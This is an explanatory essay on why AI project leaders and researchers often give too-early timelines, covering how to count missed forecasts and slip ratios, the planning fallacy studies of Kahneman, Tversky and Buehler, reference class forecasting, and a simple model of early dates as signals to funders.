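# How often AI project leaders set dates that are too early, and whether the optimism is a signal

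## How to count missed timelines

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the founders of artificial intelligence (AI), made one of the field's best-known forecasts. In *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), they predicted that a digital computer would become the world's chess champion within ten years. Simon had delivered the text as a banquet speech in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957, so the ten years ran out in November 1967. No computer came close by then. IBM's *Deep Blue* describes how the machine of that name beat the reigning champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in New York. The Computer History Museum's *Defeating the World Chess Champion* dates his loss to 11 May 1997, which means the forecast was almost thirty years too early.

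Cases like this raise the questions of how often project leaders give dates that are too early, and why people who know their field well keep giving them. Here, a project leader is someone who forecasts the arrival of something they are directing people to build. Anecdotes about chess cannot answer either question. Answering the first requires a count, with rules for which statements to include, what the leader promised in each, and when a promise has failed.

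### Inside views, outside views and base rates

The vocabulary for such counts comes largely from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Kahneman's *Beware the ‘inside view’* explains it through a project of his own. In the 1970s he assembled a team to write a school textbook on judgment and decision making for Israel's Ministry of Education. After about a year of weekly meetings, he asked everyone to write down privately how long they still needed to finish a draft. The answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how long other teams had taken from the same stage. Fox thought that about 40 percent had never finished, and he could not recall any that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten. He also rated Kahneman's team slightly below average. The team carried on and finished the book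 eight years later.

The team's guess of two years was an inside view, a forecast built from the steps of the project at hand. It took the number of chapters left and assumed the pace of the chapters already written. Fox's answer supplied an outside view, a forecast built from how similar projects turned out. Fox already knew that history when he made his own first guess, yet his guess was within the range of the others. The similar past cases are the reference class, and the share of those cases that had a given outcome is the base rate. Fox's base rate for never finishing was 40 percent. For dates given by AI project leaders, the outcome that matters is a missed date.

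Kahneman calls the accuracy of Fox's figures a fluke and admits that an informal survey from memory falls short of scientific standards. He still argues that an outside view gives a rough idea of the right range, and that an inside view can fall far outside that range without anyone on the project noticing.

An outside view depends on the choice of reference class, which is seldom obvious. In *Intuitive Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) give the example of a publisher predicting a book's sales, who could compare it with other books by the same author, books on the same topic or all hardcover novels. Narrowing the class makes the comparisons closer but leaves fewer cases, which may not cover the range of results the new book could have. Judging the date an AI company gives for its next system poses the same problem. Large software projects, public forecasts by AI researchers and promises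 by company founders are all defensible reference classes, but they may have different base rates.

Some questions have almost no reference class. Kahneman and Tversky give the date of a cure for leukaemia as an example where the forecaster has little or no record of similar outcomes to consult. Another is human-level AI, which most AI companies call artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine that can do roughly all the intellectual work a person can. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, treats AGI as a one-time event that has not yet happened, so nobody can be scored on how well they predicted it. The review adds that a good record on short, well-specified questions does not guarantee a good record on long, fuzzy ones.

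A forecast is settled once its date has passed and its outcome can be checked. A forecast of AGI by 1978 has settled and failed, while a forecast of AGI by 2040 is still open. As long as AGI has not arrived, every settled forecast of its arrival is a miss, so the miss rate would be 100 percent even if the forecasters who named later dates were superb. In 1990, a tally of settled forecasts of a computer chess champion would also have shown a 100 percent miss rate, seven years before Deep Blue won. The miss rate for AGI dates is therefore very weak evidence of how accurate the forecasters are, and better evidence has to come from goals that people have reached or formally given up.

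### Plans, field forecasts and aspirations

Another source of confusion is that a date can be a plan, a field forecast or an aspiration. A plan is about one's own project, as when Kahneman's team expected to finish in two years. A field forecast is about what anyone will achieve. Simon and Newell's chess date was a field forecast, since they did not undertake to build the champion themselves, and engineers at IBM eventually built it. An aspiration is a target that people adopt because it is worth aiming at, whether or not they are likely to reach it. Muehlhauser (2016), in a history of AI forecasts for the funder Open Philanthropy, cites a later account in which John McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine within a decade. McCarthy may have set that goal without expecting to meet it.

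Software engineers had the same problem with their own estimates. Grimstad, Jørgensen and Moløkken-Østvold reviewed textbooks and research papers for *Software Effort Estimation Terminology* and found that writers often used the term "effort estimate" without explaining it, so readers could not tell whether a figure meant the most likely, planned or budgeted effort.

Each kind of statement should fail at a different rate. An engineer who always names the date by which she thinks she has an even chance of finishing will miss half her dates if she is perfectly calibrated. If she adds enough margin to expect success nine times in ten, she should miss one in ten. A founder who sets targets he privately gives a one-in-five chance of meeting should miss four in five. He can miss that many without having misjudged the odds, though listeners who took his targets for plans will feel misled. A high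 miss rate is therefore evidence of error only if we know what odds the speaker had in mind, and AI leaders seldom state them.

### The slip ratio

A miss rate also treats a delay of a week and a delay of thirty years alike. The slip ratio measures the size of the miss:

slip ratio = time actually taken ÷ time promised

The slip ratio is the time taken divided by the time promised, both measured from the day of the statement. A ratio of 1 means on time. For the chess forecast, the time promised was 10 years and the time taken was about 39.5 years, from November 1957 to May 1997, so the ratio is about 4. For Kahneman's textbook, the time promised was two years and the time taken was eight, so the ratio is also 4.

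A ratio lets us compare the delay of a textbook with that of a chess machine. Kahneman and Tversky recommended a similar step for costs. They observed that development projects in different technologies may have nothing in common in absolute cost, but the percentage by which each one overruns its budget reflects how realistic the planners were, and that can be compared across projects. However, a ratio doesn't show how long the delay was. A repair promised in one month and done in four also has a slip ratio of 4, and nobody would call it a failure on the scale of the chess forecast, so the years of delay should be reported with the ratio.

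Ratios can also fall below 1. In 2021, forecasters expected the best AI system to solve 12.7 percent of MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, by June 2022. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists this among several cases where AI progressed faster than forecasters and experts expected. A record that omits cases where predictions were too late will show people always predicting too early.

### Goals that nobody has reached

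The formula needs a finishing date, and many goals have none. In 2011 Elon Musk, who runs the rocket company SpaceX, said that it could reach Mars within about ten years, or fifteen to twenty at worst. Fifteen years later, in June 2026, NDTV's *Elon Musk set 602 business goals in 15 years* described the goal as still ahead and the timeline as having shifted several times. Measured against the ten-year date, the slip ratio was at least 15 ÷ 10, or 1.5. The ratio rises each year until SpaceX reaches Mars. It would be 2 if that happens in 2031, and it would have no finite value if it never happens. Measured against the twenty-year worst case, the prediction had not yet failed.

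Leaving out unmet goals and averaging the rest discards the worst cases. Suppose ten teams like the ones Fox remembered had each promised to finish in two years. Six finish in seven to ten years, so their slip ratios run from 3.5 to 5, and four never finish. The median (the middle value) for the six finishers lies between the third and fourth fastest. For all ten teams, it lies between the fifth and sixth fastest, who are the two slowest finishers. Dropping the failures shifts the median towards the quicker teams and hides the 40 percent chance that a team would never finish.

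A sound count includes every unmet goal and records its ratio as "at least" the current value. The median can usually still be calculated if fewer than half the goals are unmet, but a single goal that is never met makes the mean meaningless.

### What makes a forecast hard to grade

Even with these rules, many deadlines can't be graded. According to NDTV, *New York Times* journalists went through more than 69,000 of Musk's posts and public comments and found 602 business goals with deadlines. He met about 19 percent on time and about 35 percent late or not at all. Another 33 percent were too vague to check or had no public update, and 13 percent were not yet due.

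These figures support several miss rates. Musk missed about 65 percent of the goals that the journalists could settle. If every unverifiable goal counts as a miss, he missed 78 percent of all the goals that had fallen due. If every one counts as a success, he missed 40 percent. The true rate presumably lies between the two, and the spread comes entirely from the third of the goals that nobody could grade. The published categories also combine "late" and "never", so slip ratios can't be calculated from them.

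Vague targets are the most common obstacle. The blog Conversable Economist reprinted Simon and Newell's full list of predictions in *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020). Besides the chess champion, they expected a computer within ten years to prove an important new mathematical theorem and to write music that critics would credit with considerable aesthetic value. They also expected most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs or of qualitative statements. Only the chess prediction has a clear test, and even there a strict judge could object that Deep Blue won a match but never held the title. Simon judged the predictions more leniently, and when the computer scientist William Rapaport asked him for the reference, he replied by email that he regarded them as "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and would make them again (Rapaport and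 Simon, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*, 1998).

Teams also change what they plan to deliver after they set a date. Jørgensen, in *A Critique of How We Measure and Interpret the Accuracy of Software*, lists the estimation of moving targets among the reasons why accuracy figures for software projects mislead. A team that meets its original date looks punctual even if it delivers less than it first described. The choice of target also affects how to count Tesla's record on self-driving cars. Musk's company now offers driverless rides in parts of Texas but not full autonomy across its fleet, so whether it has delivered late or has yet to deliver depends on which of the two it promised.

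It is also unclear how many times to count a prediction that someone repeats. Muehlhauser reports that the mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would reach and pass human intelligence by 1978, then in 1970 moved the date to about 1994, give or take ten years. Assuming such a machine is still unbuilt in 2026, the slip ratio is at least 64 ÷ 16, or 4, for the first guess and at least 56 ÷ 24, or about 2.3, for the second. Good was right to revise, but counting only his latest date makes him look much better than counting only his first, and counting both gives his opinion double weight. The problem is worse with a leader who says "next year" every year for a decade, because that could count as either one very large miss or ten small ones.

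The last difficulty is that these statements are not a random sample. People retell spectacular failures more often than cautious forecasts that proved right. Some of the failed forecasts may never have been made. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as promising a machine of average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Muehlhauser found that Minsky denied having said it. Muehlhauser also suspects that early sceptics had less reason to write their expectations down.

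*Publication biases toward shorter predictions*, from AI Impacts, describes how collecting predictions can add to the distortion. Ray Kurzweil bet Mitch Kapor that by 2029 a machine would pass the Turing test, which checks whether it can pass for human in conversation. One dataset recorded Kurzweil's side as a prediction but left out Kapor's, because "not by 2029" did not look like a date. AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys, which doubters also answer, and made what it called a very rough estimate that such biases together shift the median forecast by less than a decade. A bias of that size could not account for a miss of thirty years, but it could make a slightly early set of dates look clearly early.

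### Three explanations

Better counting can show how often leaders miss their dates and by how much. There are three possible explanations for why they set early dates, and more than one may apply to the same person. The first is misjudgement, where leaders believe their dates but underestimate how long their own task will take, despite knowing that similar tasks took longer. Kahneman and Tversky named this habit the planning fallacy. The second is signalling, where leaders choose early dates to influence what funders, recruits and rivals believe about them. The third is selection, where people who expect fast progress are more likely to enter the field, as AI Impacts argues in *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, so the public hears the field's dates mostly from optimists.

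## Why people underestimate how long their own work will take

Kahneman and Tversky introduced the planning fallacy in *Intuitive Prediction*, a 1977 technical report published in 1979. They observed that scientists and writers underestimate how long their projects will take, even after years of missing their own schedules, and that engineers underestimated repair times at power stations. Wishful thinking explains some of these cases, but people often make the same error even when they are penalized for it. Kahneman and Tversky therefore looked for the cause in how people reason about plans.

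Kahneman and Tversky traced this underestimation to the inside view. A builder who estimates a completion date goes through the stages of the job and assumes that the materials will arrive, the workers won't strike and the weather will hold. Each assumption is reasonable, but the date depends on all of them. If a project faces ten independent hazards and each has a 5 percent chance of delaying it, the chance of at least one delay is about 40 percent. People have poor intuitions about how small risks add up. Some planners add a margin for delays, but Kahneman and Tversky argued that it is usually too small because people anchor on their original estimate and don't adjust it enough.

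The outside view avoids the problem because the completion times of past projects already include delays from strikes and storms, so the planner doesn't have to guess what will go wrong. Kahneman and Tversky thought people were more likely to neglect this view when they knew a project in detail or were deeply involved in it, because the project then seems unique. Most project leaders meet both conditions.

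### Students and their theses

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, tested this account in five studies of university students. In one, they telephoned 37 psychology students in Canada who were finishing their honours theses. They asked each student to predict as accurately as possible when they would submit, and also when they would submit if everything went as well as possible and if everything went as badly as possible. The course coordinator recorded when each thesis came in.

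| Prediction | Average days predicted | Students who finished by then |
|---|---|---|
| Everything goes as well as possible | 27.4 | 10.8% |
| Best guess | 33.9 | 29.7% |
| Everything goes as badly as possible | 48.6 | 48.7% |

The students took 55.5 days on average, so the slip ratio for their best guesses was about 1.6. Fewer than half had finished even by their worst-case date. These averages understate the delay because they leave out four students who still hadn't submitted two semesters later. The guesses were still informative, because students who gave later dates tended to finish later. The correlation between predicted and actual times was 0.77, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship.

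In another study, Buehler and colleagues measured how confident people were in their dates. They asked 104 students to name a piece of school work and some other task, such as fixing a bicycle, that they intended to finish within a week. For the school work, the students felt 74 percent sure of meeting their dates and met 37 percent of them. For the other tasks, they felt 70 percent sure and met 43 percent. The slip ratio was about 1.8 for both. The students gave dates they expected to meet, and the researchers saw no sign that they were trying to impress anyone. Half of them knew in advance that the researchers would check their accuracy, and they were just as optimistic as the rest.

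Sixty-two of the students had school work due in an average of 12.9 days. They expected to finish in 5.9 days but took 11.0, which was closer to the deadline than to their own estimate. While 81 percent met the deadline, only 39 percent finished by the date they had predicted. Other people seldom enforce the dates that AI leaders announce for themselves.

In a later summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Buehler describes the bias in group projects, across cultures, and in conscientious people as well as procrastinators. Professional managers are prone to it too. *Planning for the planning fallacy*, a paper from the Project Management Institute, reports that many public and private projects still underperform even though managers know more and have better tools than they once did.

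### Why people don't use what they remember

In a classroom survey, the students reported finishing about two thirds of their earlier projects later than expected. Buehler and colleagues wanted to know why knowing this didn't affect the students' predictions.

In one study, researchers left 78 students alone with a tape recorder and asked them to think aloud while predicting when they would finish an assignment. About 71 percent of their thoughts were plans for the work, such as starting on Tuesday and finishing on Wednesday. Only 3 percent were about possible future problems, and 1 percent were about past problems. The recordings didn't capture everything that influenced the predictions, since the students rarely mentioned their deadlines even though their predictions followed them closely. Still, the students mostly described a plan in which nothing went wrong.

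When the researchers asked about past delays, most students could remember one. Independent raters judged that the students gave more temporary and project-specific causes for their own delays than for their friends' delays. An academic who blames a wasted weekend on visiting in-laws can likewise expect the next weekend to be productive because the in-laws will be away. Such explanations may be true, since the students chose which delays to describe and may have picked exceptional ones. But someone who treats every delay as an exception will never learn to expect delays.

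In a further experiment, people stopped underestimating only when they had to connect their past experience to the task in front of them. The researchers gave 123 students a computer tutorial that took about an hour, with a deadline one or two weeks away, and the computer recorded when each student finished. One group, which only made a prediction, expected to take 5.5 days and took 6.8. A second group first described when they usually finished similar assignments, which was about a day before the deadline. They then predicted 5.3 days and took 6.3. A third group also had to work out when they would finish if they kept to their usual habit, and to write a plausible story of how that would happen. They predicted 7.0 days and took 7.0.

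People can consider obstacles and still be too optimistic about finishing a task. In *On the psychology of self-prediction*, Poon, Koehler and Buehler (2014) asked shoppers leaving a hardware store with supplies for a home or garden project how likely they were to finish it within 30 days. They had some shoppers first consider obstacles and competing demands on their time. In this and two similar studies, they found no sign that people overlooked or discounted such barriers, but people still based their predictions too heavily on how strongly they intended to do the task. In an earlier experiment by Koehler and Poon, people who heard that their help was crucial to a student's research rated themselves more likely to take part, but hearing this made little difference to whether they did. If project leaders reason in this way, the most determined ones will name early dates even when their determination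 does little to speed up the work.

### What outside observers predict

People judge other people's plans more sceptically than their own. Buehler and colleagues asked another 123 students to predict when members of the first tutorial group would finish. These observers expected the work to take 8.5 days on average. The people doing it had predicted 5.5 days and took 6.8, so the observers' estimates were too high, and they were no more accurate overall. Nearly half of the observers mentioned the other person's past record, compared with about 2 percent of the people doing the work. Observers who saw only the person's plans, and not their past record, still expected 8.0 days. They were also much more likely to think of things that could go wrong.

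Not every study has found this pattern. *An Economic Model of the Planning Fallacy* (Brunnermeier, Papakonstantinou and Parker, 2008) cites an experiment by Hinds in which people underestimated how long novices would take at a task, and those with the most experience of the task made the largest errors. It also cites Byram, who found that people were no less optimistic when predicting for others. Outsiders may therefore be sceptical only when they don't know the work too well. If so, a rival engineer would be a worse check on an AI company's dates than someone who knows only how often such dates slip.

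### Rewards for speed and for accuracy

Wanting to finish early seems to make people's predictions more optimistic, so the planning fallacy is probably not purely a failure to consult the past. Brunnermeier and colleagues describe a survey of taxpayers in which people who expected a refund filed their returns 12 days later than they had predicted, while people who owed money filed only 4 days later than predicted. The two groups filed at about the same time, so the refund seems to have changed the prediction more than the behaviour. However, refunds were not assigned at random, and the two groups may have differed in other ways.

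Laboratory experiments avoid that problem. In one by Buehler, Griffin and Heather MacDonald, students solved two practice anagrams and then predicted how long the next would take. Students offered no bonus predicted 6.3 minutes and took 6.4. Those who could earn money by finishing quickly predicted about 4.1 minutes and took 5.4. Those who could earn money for both speed and an accurate prediction predicted about 5.8 minutes and took 5.5. The reward for speed made the predictions too short, and adding a reward for accuracy lengthened them. Byram found a similar effect of paying for speed in an origami task. When folding quickly paid more, the median prediction fell from 7.8 to 5.0 minutes, while the median time taken fell only from 8.8 to 7.8.

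Rewards for accuracy have had less consistent effects. MacDonald (1995) ran two anagram experiments for her master's thesis, *The Effect of Accuracy Motivation and Directional Motivation on the Optimistic Bias*. In the first, a prize for accurate prediction made the bias larger, mainly because the students worked more slowly. She did not find this effect in the second, where a prize for speed led students to predict earlier finishes and to work faster. MacDonald also asked the students what they had been thinking. Those competing for accuracy were more likely to average their past times, while those competing for speed were more likely to dismiss them and expect to improve.

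A leader who is rewarded for being first is in much the same position as the students who earned money for speed, but may still sincerely believe the early date. Simmons and Massey (2012) offered people large rewards for correctly predicting games, and fans were still much more likely than neutrals to pick the fans' favourite team. Many of the optimists also gave answers to follow-up questions that suggested they believed their predictions. Supporting a team is different from running a project, but the experiment shows that hope can distort predictions even when people are paid to be accurate.

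### Optimism as a pleasure paid for later

Brunnermeier and colleagues built a model in which such optimism makes sense. They assume people get part of their happiness from what they expect to happen, so believing a task will be easy makes the present more pleasant. But someone who expects little work puts off too much of it and is worse off later.

In the model, a person divides a task between two periods, and long stretches of work are disproportionately unpleasant:

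cost of a period = ½ × (hours worked)²

Suppose that each half of a task takes six hours, and that the strain of working in a period is half the square of the hours worked. A realist works six hours in each of two periods, for a total strain of 18 + 18 = 36. An optimist believes that the second half will take only two hours, so she expects eight hours of work in total. She does four in the first period and leaves what she thinks are four for the second. Eight actually remain, so her total strain is 8 + 32 = 40.

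So far the realist is better off. But each of them also spends the first period anticipating the second, which adds a further cost in the model. The realist expects a second period that costs 18, while the optimist expects one that costs only 8. Adding these brings the realist's total to 54 and the optimist's to 48, so the optimist is better off overall. For someone who gives no weight to memories of past work, the best belief in the model is always one third of the true amount remaining, as in this example. Complete realism is never best, because moving a few minutes of work from one period to the other barely raises the cost of the work, while expecting less work brings immediate relief.

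Under this model, people would predict the same early date even if nobody else heard it, so their optimism is misjudgement rather than signalling. The model leaves open whether an audience makes people more optimistic, which Pezzo, Pezzo and Stone tested by comparing public with anonymous predictions. It also does not cover strategic misrepresentation, where planners knowingly give a low figure to win approval.

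The model implies that rewards for speed should make the bias worse and rewards for accuracy should reduce it, as the anagram experiment found, and that there should be no bias when finishing early brings no relief. This may be why people predict short laboratory tasks fairly well, since a student who finishes an anagram early often just sits and waits. People underestimated the time needed for a more tedious task, assembling a computer stand. Byram asked them how long they would need, and six months later she asked some of them again just before they had to build it. The average estimate was 66 minutes when the job was only a possibility and 48 minutes when it was about to start, but the job took 76 minutes.

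People who know they will put work off can also be expected to set themselves deadlines, though looser ones than an outsider would choose for them. Ariely and Wertenbroch found this among executive students who had three papers to write in a term. Most of those who could choose their own deadlines set some before the final week, but students whose teacher imposed evenly spaced deadlines got better grades.

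Other results fit the model less well. It predicts that people who predict more accurately should start sooner and finish earlier, but rewarding students for accuracy had little effect on when they finished. The model also can't easily explain why the tutorial students lost their bias when they connected the past to the present, since this changed neither the work nor the rewards. Brunnermeier and colleagues tested their model mostly on experiments that others had already published, which is a weaker test than predicting new results.

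### Whether people misremember how long things took

Roy, Christenfeld and McKenzie (2005) argued instead that people do consult their memories, but remember past tasks as shorter than they were. A forecast based on those memories would be too early even if the forecaster used them carefully. If this is right, asking people to think harder about the past won't help much, and they need written records.

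The experiments by Buehler and colleagues suggest that faulty memory can't be the whole explanation. Their students remembered being late for most of their projects. In the tutorial experiment, students recalled usually finishing about a day before a deadline, but they finished the tutorial several days before it. Predictions based on those memories would have been too late, but the students' predictions were too early, which suggests that they had set the memories aside. However, these were memories of when a task was finished. People may still misremember how many hours it took, so faulty memory could explain errors in estimates of effort.

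### Reference class forecasting

Kahneman and Tversky also proposed a way to correct intuitive forecasts, which is now known as reference class forecasting. The forecaster chooses a reference class and finds the average and the spread of its outcomes. She then makes an intuitive estimate for the case at hand and judges how closely such estimates have matched outcomes before. Finally, she moves her estimate towards the class average:

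corrected estimate = class average + r × (intuitive estimate − class average)

Here r is the correlation between past estimates and outcomes. Kahneman and Tversky describe a publishing expert who expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, when similar books sell 4,000 on average. The expert believes that, given two manuscripts, he could pick the better seller 80 percent of the time. Kahneman and Tversky convert this into a rough correlation of 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, so the corrected estimate is 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000 = 8,800 copies. If he could do no better than a coin toss, r would be 0 and he should predict 4,000 for every book. The same calculation moves an early completion date towards the average for similar projects.

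This method will almost never predict an exceptional success, and an expert might object to it for that reason. Kahneman and Tversky accepted this limitation, but replied that a forecaster who tries to predict exceptions will also wrongly label many ordinary cases as exceptional. The objection matters for AI because leaders often argue that their project is the exception.

Kahneman and Tversky warned that nobody had yet tested their procedure systematically. Buehler's summary for SPSP reports that reference class forecasting has since made forecasts for large construction projects more accurate, and suggests that it may help with personal ones. The results of the tutorial experiment were more mixed. Among students who connected their past to the task, 60 percent finished by the date they had predicted, compared with 29 percent of those who only made a prediction. But the first group's predictions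 were off by an average of 1.9 days in either direction, compared with 1.8 days for the second. Fewer students in the first group finished late, but more finished early, so the average error didn't shrink. The method would therefore help a leader miss fewer of the dates she sets, even if it didn't help her predict more accurately when the work will end.

### Tasks that nobody has done before

These experiments used tasks with a clear end that many people had reached before. Reference class forecasting depends on such cases. In an essay on Read the Sequences, Eliezer Yudkowsky recommends that people whose project broadly resembles earlier ones ask how long those took and ignore whatever seems special about their own. Human-level AI has no past cases for a leader to ignore. Parts of the work, such as building a data centre or releasing a product, have been done before, and the planning fallacy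 applies to them more directly.

The size of the errors is another reason for caution. Brunnermeier and colleagues used a survey by Roy, Christenfeld and McKenzie to calculate that the average prediction in eight studies was 26 percent below the average time taken, a slip ratio of about 1.35. The ratio was 1.6 for the thesis students and about 4 for Simon and Newell's chess date. The chess date was a single forecast about a field rather than a plan, but an error of the size seen in everyday tasks would have extended its ten years to only fourteen to eighteen.

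The error may grow when people know less about what they are predicting. Kahneman and Tversky describe studies in which people gave ranges that they were 98 percent sure contained the right answer. The answer should have fallen outside the range 2 percent of the time, but it typically did so more than 25 percent of the time. In one test, the rate was 15 percent for the distance between London and Tel Aviv and 28 percent for the distance between New Delhi and Peking, which is about as long but was less familiar to the respondents. Weather forecasters predicting the next day's temperature showed no such overconfidence. They make the same kind of forecast repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right, which nobody predicting human-level AI can do.

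## Whether an early date works as a signal of confidence

Investors, engineers and rivals use the dates that project leaders give in public to decide whether to fund, join or compete with a project. A leader may therefore name an early date as a signal to these people, without having misjudged the work. How much they can learn from the date depends on what the leader loses by missing it.

### Costly signals and cheap talk

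A costly signal is informative because a weak sender loses more by sending it than a strong one does. A company that makes reliable washing machines can promise ten years of free repairs at little expense, while the same promise could bankrupt a company whose machines keep breaking. Buyers can therefore treat the guarantee as evidence of reliability. Cheap talk is a statement that carries no penalty for the speaker if it proves false. Both companies can call their machines reliable, so buyers learn nothing from the claim. Cheap talk can still inform when speaker and listener want the same thing, as when one driver waves another through a junction. A project leader who needs money and a funder who wants to back only the best projects have less closely matched interests than the two drivers.

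A date can work either way. Suppose an early date brings a project 10 units of support, in money or recruits. A strong project misses the date 30 percent of the time and a weak one 80 percent. A leader gains by naming it if

support gained > chance of missing × cost of a miss

If the penalty for a miss is 20 units, the strong project's expected penalty is 0.3 × 20 = 6, so its leader gains 4 units on average by naming the date. The weak project's expected penalty is 0.8 × 20 = 16, which is more than the 10 units the support is worth, so its leader is better off not naming the date. If the penalty is only 5, the expected penalties are 1.5 and 4. Both leaders then gain by naming the date, and listeners can't tell the projects apart.

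| Cost of a miss | Expected cost for the strong project | Expected cost for the weak project | Who gains by naming the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.5 | 4 | Both |
| 20 | 6 | 16 | Only the strong project |
| 40 | 12 | 32 | Neither |

The early date distinguishes strong projects from weak ones only if the penalty for missing it is between 12.5 units (10 ÷ 0.8) and about 33 (10 ÷ 0.3). If the penalty is smaller, every leader sets the early date, and if it is larger, none do.

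Funders who realise that every project names the early date will presumably give less funding to projects that name it, but weak projects may still gain by doing so. Suppose funders give 10 units to a project they know is strong, nothing to one they think is weak, and something in between when they are unsure. If half of all projects are strong and all of them name the early date, each gets 5 units. If a miss costs 5 units, the weak projects still gain, because their expected cost is 4. The strong projects get 5 units instead of the 10 they would get if they could prove their strength.

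Larger rewards also weaken the signal. If the early date brought 30 units instead of 10, the leader of a weak project would name it even with a penalty of 20 for missing, because the expected penalty is only 16. To preserve the signal, the penalty has to grow with the money on offer, and there is no guarantee that it will.

An early date can also be a weaker signal when the task is very hard. If the strong project misses 70 percent of the time and the weak one 80 percent, the range of penalties for a miss at which only the strong one gains from setting an early date shrinks to between 12.5 and 14.3 units. Nobody knows how much more likely a strong laboratory is than a weak one to build human-level AI by a given year. If the difference is small, listeners can learn little from the date, whatever the penalty for a miss.

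Leaders also lose less by missing a distant deadline. If a leader discounts future losses by 5 percent a year, a loss of 20 units twenty years from now counts as about 7.5 today. The leader of a weak project would then name the date. With these figures, the signal fails for any deadline about ten or more years away, even without counting leaders who expect to have retired by then.

The calculation also assumes that leaders know which kind of project they run. A leader who wrongly believes that her weak project is strong will put her chance of missing the date at 30 percent, expect to gain 4 units, and name the date. On average, she will lose 6 units. A penalty for missing deters only leaders who doubt their own dates, so the planning fallacy can make the signal unreliable even if it would work among leaders who judged their projects accurately.

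### When listeners discount every date

Experienced listeners may correct for optimism. Suppose they have noticed that projects take twice as long as promised, so they double every estimate they hear. Two leaders each need four years. The first promises two, and listeners correctly expect four. The second honestly says four, and listeners expect eight because they add an allowance for delays that she has already included. She is better off promising two years like her rival. Early dates then mislead only newcomers who take them literally, but leaders keep giving them because the first to stop would look slower than her rivals.

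In a discussion of the planning fallacy on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, one participant argued that employees who stop overstating what they can do may be marked down twice, because employers may expect overstatement. Another replied that it depends on whether people are judged on their plans, which favors big plans, or on finished work, which favors realistic ones. Even a missed deadline may do an optimistic team member little harm, because the boss may remember that person's optimism and blame the group for the failure.

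Giving a late date can also make a person look bad for reasons that have little to do with ability. *Giving calibrated time estimates can have social costs*, a post from the same community, describes a colleague, Jane, who says she can finish a job in a day. Anyone who asks for longer seems to be trying less hard or accusing Jane of lying. The post adds that people dislike hearing that work will take longer, even though an accurate estimate would make the whole project easier to plan. A chief executive who thinks AGI will take fifteen years is in a similar position if her rivals promise it within three.

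One objection raised in the LessWrong exchange was that people also misjudge how long it will take to cook a meal or do a workout, when they have nobody to impress. One reply was that a habit only has to help on average to persist, so someone who has learnt to sound optimistic at work may stay optimistic in the kitchen, where it brings no benefit. That is possible, but it makes the signalling explanation harder to test, since no private error could then count against it. Misjudgement is a simpler explanation for the meal and the workout. An audience may still make an existing error worse, and an experiment can test that.

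### Predictions with and without an audience

Pezzo, Pezzo and Stone (2006), in *The social implications of planning*, ran an experiment with 85 people. The researchers led half of the participants to believe they had failed to finish a first task on time. Everyone then predicted how long a second task would take, either anonymously or to an experimenter they already knew. The researchers expected people to be more optimistic when they had an impression to protect, and most optimistic when they also believed they had just failed.

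People who spoke to the experimenter predicted that they would finish sooner than they did, while the anonymous group showed no such bias. The apparent failure on the first task made no significant difference, either alone or combined with the audience. The study therefore supports the idea that people shorten their estimates for an audience, but not that they do so to repair a damaged reputation.

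The spoken predictions also correlated less closely with the time people took. If everyone had cut their honest estimate by the same fraction, the correlation would have stayed the same and a listener could have corrected the bias by adding the time back. The weaker correlation suggests that people adjusted by different fractions. In that case, a listener who doubles every predicted time will be roughly right about the group but still wrong about who will finish first.

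Pezzo and colleagues had only about 21 people for each combination of failure and audience, which is too few to detect a modest interaction. Finding no bias in the anonymous group also doesn't prove that the true bias was zero. The two conditions differed in more than one way, since one group spoke and the other did not have to face anybody. People may have given short times to please someone they knew rather than to look competent. A larger experiment could vary these things separately by having people write predictions under their names, tell them to a stranger or seal them until the work is finished.

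The earlier experiments on the planning fallacy are weaker evidence against signaling than they appear, because Buehler and colleagues telephoned the thesis students, who may have wanted to impress the researcher on the call. Still, the students were too optimistic even about their worst-case dates, which a wish to impress seems unlikely to explain.

### Whether confidence wins status

Signalling confidence helps project leaders only if their audiences reward it. *A Status-Enhancement Account of Overconfidence* (Anderson, Brion, Moore and Kennedy, 2012) reported six studies of people who overestimated their own abilities. In one, business students working in project groups marked which names and events they recognised from a list that included some invented ones. Those who claimed to know the most invented items had the highest status in their groups at the end of the term. Another study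 found that overconfident people behaved in ways that made them look competent, so their colleagues appear to have mistaken confidence for ability.

Anderson and colleagues also found that increasing people's desire for status made them more overconfident. A leader who badly wants to be seen as the front-runner might therefore come to believe in an earlier date as well as announce one.

How people judge overconfidence once they know the results seems to depend on how it was expressed. Tenney and colleagues (2019), in *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, had participants judge possible collaborators or advisers who were either overconfident or cautious, and who expressed their confidence either in words or through their manner. Participants preferred the overconfident people at first in both cases. After learning how everyone had performed, they rated people who had made overconfident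 claims below the cautious ones, but still preferred those who had only looked confident to the cautious ones. People who only look confident have room to deny having promised anything, because they made no bold claim that can be compared with the result.

A dated forecast is a claim in words, so these results suggest that a leader who misses the date is likely to lose credibility. Vague wording may restore the protection that a confident manner gives, because a founder who promises "something like AGI" by a certain year can later argue about what that meant. Participants in the experiments also learnt the outcomes promptly, whereas a funder may have to wait ten years and will have heard many newer promises by then.

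People may convince themselves before they try to convince anyone else. In *Deception and Self-Deception*, Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019) gave people a difficult test, then told half of them that they could earn money by persuading others that they had done well. That half became more overconfident about their results, even in the beliefs they reported privately. Participants also received partly random feedback, which made some of them more confident by luck. Those people were then more persuasive face to face.

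This result makes it harder to separate misjudgement from signalling. A founder preparing to meet investors may come to believe in an early date because the meeting is coming up. Her private estimate would then match the date she announces, even though her audience caused the error.

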